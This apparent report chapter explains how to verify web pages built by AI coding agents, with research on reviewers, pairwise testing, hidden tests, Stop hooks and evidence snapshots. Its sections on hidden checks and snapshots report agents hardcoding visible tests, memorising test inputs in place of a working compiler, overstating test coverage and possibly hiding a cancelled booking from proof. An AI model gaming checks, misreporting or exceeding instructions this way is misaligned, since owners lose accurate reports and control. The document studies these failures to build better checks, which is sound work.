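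The best reviewer also depended on the kind of work. On code, Opus 4.6 in a fresh session had an F1 of 40.7%, while GPT-5.4 had 29.8% with the same information. On documents, GPT-5.4 had 40.7% and Opus 4.6 had 24.5%. Song did not test these differences for significance, but they are a reason not to assume that a different model will review an agent's code better.

Finding errors is useful only if the agent then fixes them. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (Tanveer, 2026) measured both steps on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite solved each problem once, and different reviewers examined the same solutions. If a reviewer rejected a solution, Flash-Lite received the criticism and had one chance to revise.

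| Reviewer | Wrong solutions rejected | Correct solutions rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 52% |
| Fresh call to the same model | 85% | 35% | 58% |
| gpt-oss-20b, from another company | 56% | 2% | 64% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model | 4% | 0% | 52% |

Only review by gpt-oss-20b improved accuracy significantly, but its lead over same-model grading was not significant, so the study doesn't establish that the different model was better. The two reviewers differed mainly in strictness and were about equally good at separating right from wrong solutions. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected, was 75% for the same model and 77% for gpt-oss-20b.

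After a rejection, the first model fixed 12 of the 27 wrong solutions that gpt-oss-20b had flagged, but only 9 of the 41 that the same-model reviewer had flagged. The stricter reviewer also rejected 18 correct solutions. The first model returned 15 of them unchanged and made the other three wrong. If it had followed all 18 criticisms, accuracy would have been lower than with no review. A developer who makes an evaluator more sceptical should also count how often it rejects good work.

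Tanveer counted unreadable reviews as acceptances. Because 16% of gpt-oss-20b's reviews were unreadable, the model may have looked more lenient than it was. Mathematics problems are also much shorter than software projects, and the reviewers couldn't run anything.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, compared many more pairs of models. They used 37 models with up to 72 billion parameters on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic puzzles and general knowledge. They measured what a grader adds when a model keeps trying until the grader accepts an answer:

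Grader's gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

Suppose four of ten booking pages work, and a grader accepts three of those four along with two broken ones. Three of the five accepted pages work, or 60%, which is 20 points above the 40% for all ten pages. Accepting all ten would leave the rate at 40%.

Models gained least from grading themselves, more from a grader in the same model family, and most from a grader in a different family. The gain was smaller when the two models' answers were more alike, which fits the evidence that models share errors. More accurate models were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family.

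Some of the difference may arise because a strong model that grades itself has mostly correct answers to grade, which leaves little to improve. In other pairings, it also grades weaker models that have more to gain. Reasoning models may also gain less from a separate self-check because they already check their work as they go. Lu and colleagues found signs of such checking in 96% of answers from the Qwen3 models, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

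Song did not compare the models with human reviewers in these experiments because expert review of 30 varied pieces of work would have cost too much. The pair of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 missed 65 of the 150 planted errors, but the experiment can't show how many of those a person would have found.

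## Writing the conditions of use into the check

An evaluator tests a booking page on a phone only if someone asks for that, and "works on mobile" is too vague a request. An agent could meet it with a screenshot from a narrow desktop window, and the restaurant owner would have no agreed test to show that the page had failed.

### From a request to a check

A useful check names a device, an action the guest takes, a measure the agent records, and a limit that separates a pass from a fail. "Device" here covers all the conditions the agent has to set, including the browser and the connection. The table turns "works on mobile" into five checks.

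| Device and conditions | Action | Measure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulated iPhone 14, WebKit | Book a table for four on Friday | Attempts that store the right date, time and number of guests | 5 out of 5 |
| Real iPhone, Safari, on-screen keyboard open | Fill in the last field | Visible part of the "Book" button | All of it |
| Mid-range phone, imitated by throttling | Tap a date in the calendar | Time until the screen changes | 200 ms |
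| Emulated phone, 1.6 megabits per second, 150 ms delay | Tap "Book" twice | Number of stored bookings | Exactly one |
| Two emulated phones at once | Both guests try to book the last table | Number of stored bookings | Exactly one |

A limit leaves the agent less room to explain a fault away. If the limit is three seconds, a test booking that takes nine has failed, and the agent must either make it faster or report the failure.

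An owner who doesn't know what a pixel ratio is can still tell the agent that most guests book on iPhones, often in the street, and that a double booking is worse than a slow page. The agent can turn this into settings and limits, which the owner can read before the work begins. OpenAI's *Best practices*, a guide to Codex, recommends that a prompt include a "Done when" line stating what must be true before the task is complete. Its examples are passing tests, changed behaviour and a bug that no longer occurs. None of these specifies a device, so an owner who copied them could still get a check that runs only on a desktop.

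### Seventy-two combinations and nine runs

Suppose the owner wants the basic booking test to cover three screen widths, three browser engines, two pixel ratios, two input methods and two connection speeds. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2, or 72 combinations.

Pairwise testing uses a smaller set of runs in which every pair of values appears together at least once. For example, at least one run must combine touch with WebKit, and at least one must combine the narrowest screen with a slow connection. Three widths and three engines make nine pairs, and a run can contain only one of them, so the set needs at least nine runs. These nine are enough:

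| Run | Width | Engine | Pixel ratio | Input | Connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 390 | Chromium | 1 | Mouse | Fast |
| 2 | 390 | Firefox | 2 | Touch | Slow |
| 3 | 390 | WebKit | 2 | Touch | Fast |
| 4 | 820 | Chromium | 2 | Touch | Fast |
| 5 | 820 | Firefox | 1 | Touch | Slow |
| 6 | 820 | WebKit | 2 | Mouse | Slow |
| 7 | 1,280 | Chromium | 2 | Touch | Slow |
| 8 | 1,280 | Firefox | 2 | Mouse | Fast |
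| 9 | 1,280 | WebKit | 1 | Touch | Fast |

The five properties have 57 pairs of values. A single desktop run covers ten of them, and the nine runs cover all 57. The saving grows with the number of properties. If the owner adds four kinds of guest data, such as a very long name, the 72 combinations become 288, but the minimum number of pairwise runs rises only from nine to 12.

The method works because most faults depend on only a few conditions. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), summarises studies from 1999 to 2004 which found that one or two conditions caused most software failures. In a NASA database, a single value triggered 67% of failures, and testing all pairs of values would have caught 93%. The oversized canvas in Raccoon Heist appeared at any pixel ratio above 1, so six of the nine runs would have exposed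 it.

Pairwise testing can miss a fault that needs three conditions. Suppose the booking page shows a loading panel on narrow screens when the connection is slow, and WebKit fails to remove it. The fault needs a width of 390, WebKit and a slow connection. Each pair of these conditions appears in the table, but no run has all three, so all nine runs would pass. A guest with an iPhone and a weak signal would ordinarily meet all three.

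NIST therefore warns that testing all pairs is not enough. In its studies, nearly all failures involved between one and six conditions, and tests of every four- to six-way combination found all the faults that exhaustive testing did. Pages built by agents may differ from the older programs in those studies, but the booking page has only five properties, so it is practical to test every combination. If each run takes 30 seconds, the agent can do the nine runs in under five minutes after every change and all 72 in 36 minutes before release.

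### Which conditions to test first

Pairwise testing treats all values as equally important, but guests don't use them equally. The owner can rank conditions by the loss to expect if nobody tests them:

Expected loss = booking attempts × chance of a fault × cost of each failed attempt

Suppose the restaurant gets 1,000 attempts a month and loses $60 on each one that fails. If 500 come from iPhones and there is a 10% chance that the page fails on iPhones, the expected loss is $3,000. If ten come from tablets running Firefox, with the same chance of a fault, the expected loss is $60. A rare condition can still deserve an early test if failure is expensive. If 30 guests a month pay a deposit over a slow connection, and a double charge would cost the restaurant $300 each time, a 10% chance of that fault gives an expected loss of $900.

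The chance of a fault is a guess, so the formula is better for ranking conditions than for setting a budget. Usage figures can also mislead. If the restaurant's old page was broken on phones, its records will show few phone bookings, and phones will look unimportant. Visit counts would be a better guide than completed bookings. The page still needs a minimum test with screen readers, wherever they rank.

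### Fixing the checks before the work starts

An agent that writes its checks after building the page can fit them to what it built. Settling the checks before building prevents this, as in the agreements between Anthropic's generator and evaluator. It also gives the owner a chance to correct a misreading while it is still easy to fix. For example, the check "the date comes from the guest's phone" might prompt the owner to mention guests who book from abroad.

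The agent can also run the checks before it builds anything. They should fail, because the page doesn't exist yet. A check that passes at this stage would also pass a broken page. In test-driven development, a long-established programming method, developers first watch a test fail, then write code to make it pass. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) caution in *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* that writing tests first doesn't show that anyone saw the relevant failure. For example, a booking test might fail because the browser isn't installed, not because the page is missing.

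Asking an agent to test more, without saying what to test, seems to do little to help it solve tasks. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* compared 2,000 pairs of runs under different instructions about writing tests. The agents started or stopped writing test files as asked in 37% to 93% of tasks, depending on the model. The share of solved tasks did not change significantly for any of the four models.

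*OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) found much the same on 26 long engineering tasks, such as speeding up databases and designing an aircraft. The agents could test their work on some cases, while others stayed hidden. Across 14 models, scores averaged 18 points higher on the visible cases than on the hidden ones. On two of the tasks, the researchers gave agents another hour with finished work and told some of them to check every change against the visible cases. Those agents kept their original work in 18% of runs, against 3% for the others, but scored no better.

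The gap averaged 10.6 points when the visible and hidden cases were of the same kind, and 23.8 when they differed by design. Cole and colleagues didn't test websites, and they selected tasks that models did badly on, so the gaps may be a different size for websites. But the pattern suggests that the owner would gain more from adding real phone conditions to the checks than from having the agent repeat desktop tests.

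### What hiding the checks changes

If an agent can see the exact checks, it can write code that passes those checks but few others. In *AgentSWE*, 11 attempts to build a new agent scored at least 90 on the visible cases but averaged 9.9 on the hidden ones. In one of these attempts, the agent had written the two visible cases into the code.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 30 programming tasks, from a small text parser to an operating system. The visible tests covered one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combined the same features. For a database, the visible tests might sort records and join tables separately, while a hidden test did both in one request. Every leading agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. One agent wrote a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs in place of a working compiler.

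The gap tended to grow with the size of the program. Near the top of the range (the 90th percentile), it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code, although size explained only a fifth of the variation. Zhao and colleagues go too far in calling the whole gap "reward hacking". The memorised table fits that description, but the same gap appears when an agent honestly tries to make two features work together and fails.

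Hidden checks also have drawbacks. An agent can't repair a fault it never learns about, and a hidden check may test for something nobody asked for. *SpecBench* avoids the second problem because its hidden tests add no new requirements. Warning the agent doesn't replace a hidden test. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents knew that hidden data existed and that memorising the visible data wouldn't help, yet all five runs did worse on the hidden data. Every run had the same warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped.

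Spotify's *Background Coding Agents* (2025) describes a compromise in which the agent can call a tool that checks its work, but doesn't know which checks the tool runs or how. If a check fails, the agent receives the relevant error messages so it can fix the fault. An agent that calls such a tool many times could still learn to satisfy it. Cole and colleagues point out that with repeated access to a final grader, it is hard to tell real improvement from fitting the test.

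For the booking page, the owner could show the agent every condition and limit, such as that a guest will book on a slow iPhone, but hide the name, date and number of guests the test will use. The owner could also keep a few test bookings hidden and run them only once, at the end.

### Checks that the harness enforces

An instruction to test on a phone works only if the agent follows it. Anthropic's *Best practices*, a guide to Claude Code, describes several ways to enforce a check. The user can ask for it in the prompt, set it as a /goal condition that a second model evaluates, or have a fresh model try to disprove the result. The strictest option is a Stop hook, a script that runs whenever the agent tries to finish and sends it back to work if the check fails.

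After a Stop hook blocks eight times in a row, Claude Code overrides it and lets the agent finish, so an owner can't assume that the booking test passed just because the run ended. The final report should include the script's last result.

Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) advises developers to write down any check they keep doing by hand, so that the agent can repeat it. A team can then run the same check on every proposed change, whoever wrote it. The restaurant's nine runs would suit this well, since they are tedious to set up by hand each time.

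Spotify uses a Stop hook to run all relevant checks before its agent can propose a change. A model then compares the change with the original request. Across thousands of sessions, this model rejected about a quarter, most often because the agent had gone beyond its instructions. The agent corrected itself in half of those cases, leaving about one session in eight uncorrected. Spotify hadn't yet evaluated the judging model, so nobody knows how many of its rejections were right.

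Enforcement guarantees only that the check runs, whatever conditions it uses. When Spotify published its account, its checks ran only on Linux computers with one type of processor. The company's iPhone apps need a Mac, so the checks didn't cover them. Meiklejohn's 52 automatic safeguards had a similar limit, since each came from a past incident.

### Real phones, gradual release and real visitors

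Testing for some conditions requires a real phone, and other conditions appear only when guests start using the page. The table gives an example of what each kind of check can find and miss.

| Check | Fault it can find | Fault it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Automated run on an emulated phone | The form is wider than the screen | The on-screen keyboard covers the button |
| Test on a real phone | The keyboard covers the button | The page fails on a model that nobody tried |
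| Gradual release | The page fails on an unusual phone or with an unusual name | The fault affects too few guests to notice |
| Monitoring of real visitors | Bookings fall after a browser update | The page fails before it can send any data |

A test on a real phone covers what emulation leaves out, including Safari, the graphics chip and the effects of heat. It takes longer to set up and covers only that phone. Three phones chosen from those the restaurant's visitors use would probably reveal more than ten chosen at random. An agent can operate a phone through a cable or a rental service, but someone has to give it access.

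In a gradual release, the restaurant sends a small share of guests to the new page while the rest use the old one. This limits the damage, but a small group can easily miss a rare fault. Suppose a fault stops 2% of guests from booking. If 50 guests see the new page, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that none of them encounters the fault. It takes about 150 guests to have a 95% chance of at least one failure. Even then, the restaurant may mistake the failure for a guest changing their mind.

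After the release, the restaurant can keep monitoring by counting taps on "Book" and comparing them with stored bookings for each type of device. If phone guests tap 100 times but the database gains only 60 bookings, something is wrong. Comparing visits with bookings gives weaker evidence, because many phone visitors may only want the address. Neither comparison identifies the cause, and some guests will have failed to book before either one reveals a problem.

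The owner should also set limits for these stages in advance. One rule could be to restore the old page if fewer than 90 of the first 100 phone taps on "Book" lead to a stored booking. Without such a rule, an agent watching the figures could explain away a poor result, as it could with a slow test.

### Snapshots as proof

After a check, someone still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. In *SmartSnap*, Cai, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained agents to collect that evidence themselves while doing tasks on Android phones, such as recording an expense or turning on a dark theme.

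When the agent finishes, it picks out the steps that prove the result. Each piece of evidence is an action and the screen right after it. The agent submits only the step numbers, and the software copies the records, so the agent can't rewrite them. If its history contains no good proof, it can take extra steps to create some. After recording an expense, for example, it might open the expense list to show the new entry.

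A separate model, DeepSeek-R1, judges this evidence without seeing the rest of the run and must treat anything the evidence doesn't show as not done. In training, an agent earned 0.2 points for relevant evidence, even if the evidence proved that it had failed. The agent earned another 0.8 if the judge accepted the task as complete in at least two of three readings.

Cai and colleagues tested the agents on AndroidLab, a set of 138 tasks in nine apps on virtual phones. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models completed.

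| Model | Prompt only | Trained on older examples without evidence | Trained on examples with evidence | After reinforcement learning with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 20.3% | 23.9% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.1% | 19.6% | 26.8% | 36.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.1% | 22.5% | 29.0% | 34.8% |

The paper reports gains of up to 26.08% for 8B models and 16.66% for "30B" models, though the larger model has 32 billion parameters. These gains are in percentage points, measured from the prompt-only result to the final one, so they include everything the agents learned in training, not just how to collect evidence. A fairer comparison would use agents trained with the same reinforcement learning but without evidence, and the results don't include any. Even the two middle columns differ in more than one way, because the older examples came from a different source than the new ones.

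The results measure how often agents completed tasks, so they don't show whether the agents made fewer false success reports. The final scores came from another model, GLM4. The best of these agents still failed almost two-thirds of the tasks.

A snapshot is evidence only of what appears in it. A picture of "Your table is reserved" on an emulated iPhone doesn't show whether the database saved the booking or whether the page works on other phones. The snapshots in *SmartSnap* were text descriptions of the screen, and such a description might list a button that the keyboard on a real phone would cover.

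The agent also chooses which snapshots to submit. An agent that cancelled another guest's booking to free the table could leave the cancellation out of its snapshots and still prove that the new booking exists. A snapshot can also be out of date. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes logged in correctly and then clicked "Logout", so a snapshot from before the click would have been genuine but misleading.

### Reporting what the agent did not test

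A report can make these limits visible by listing untested conditions beside the results. For the booking page, it might look like this:

| Condition | Result | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Real iPhone with the keyboard open | Not tested | No phone available |
| Screen reader | Not tested | No check written |
| Nine pairwise runs | 9 of 9 passed | Stored bookings and test log |
| Two taps on a slow connection | Passed, one booking stored | Database entry |
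| Two guests, one table | Failed, two bookings stored | Database entries |

Every result should also identify the version of the page. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) ties each verdict to the exact version of the work, the version of the checker and the environment in which the check ran. If the agent fixes the double booking after the nine runs, those results apply to the old page, so the agent has to repeat the runs. Jarmak also lets an agent mark its own work only as ready for verification. The work counts as complete once independent evidence confirms it.

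The report can give its coverage as a number. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, by Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, describes how to measure the share of combinations that any set of tests covers, even one not designed for that purpose. The nine runs cover all 57 pairs of values and 84 of the 134 possible combinations of three, or 63%. These figures are more informative than "fully tested", but they count only the values on the list. If the list omits the keyboard, a set of tests could cover every combination without ever opening it.

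Anthropic's guide similarly recommends that users have Claude show the test output, the commands it ran or a screenshot, instead of asserting success. Anthropic says that reviewing such evidence is faster than repeating the check, but gives no measurements. Faster review also doesn't necessarily lead to better decisions. A trial could test this by giving two groups of owners the same working and broken pages, one group with "done and tested" and the other with a table like the one above, and counting how many broken pages each group publishes.

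Owners may not read a long report carefully. According to Anthropic's guide, users just click through permission requests after about ten of them. They may skim a table of 40 results in the same way. Putting failures and untested conditions at the top would make an owner more likely to read them.

### Conditions that nobody thought of

A list covers only the conditions someone put on it. Pairwise testing can combine those conditions in unexpected ways, but it can't add a missing one. If nobody lists the keyboard, all 72 runs will miss the button it covers.

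Agents could help users identify conditions they have missed, since an agent has probably seen far more discussion of phone keyboards and time zones than a restaurant owner has. Both OpenAI and Anthropic suggest having the agent interview the user before it starts on larger or vaguer tasks, and Anthropic says that Claude will ask about edge cases the user may not have considered.

But the available measurements, though indirect, give some reason for caution. In half the runs in *OWE-Bench*, the agent warned that its work might not hold up beyond the cases it had. Agents in those runs overestimated their hidden scores by as much as agents in the other runs, so naming the risk evidently didn't lead them to allow for it. An agent's suggestion that the keyboard may cover the button is of little use until it becomes a check that specifies a phone, an action, a measure and a limit.

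Agents also tend to choose easy cases. *SCATE* (2026) reports that coding agents told to test as much of a program as possible still favoured simple functions and direct paths through the code. In one case, Google's Gemini CLI called its tests "generated and verified" when they had covered only 31% of the program's branches, the points where it can go one way or another. An agent proposing conditions for a booking page might likewise suggest three screen sizes but omit a connection that drops during payment.

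A direct measurement would start from faults that real visitors found on websites. Researchers would give an agent only the original request for each site, ask it to list the conditions to test, and count how many of the faults those conditions would have triggered. They would also need to count useless suggestions, because an agent could catch every fault by listing more conditions than anyone has time to test.

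The owner will still discover some conditions only when a guest complains. If someone books from abroad and gets a table on the wrong day, the owner can add "phone set to another time zone" to the list, and the agent will test that condition after every later change.
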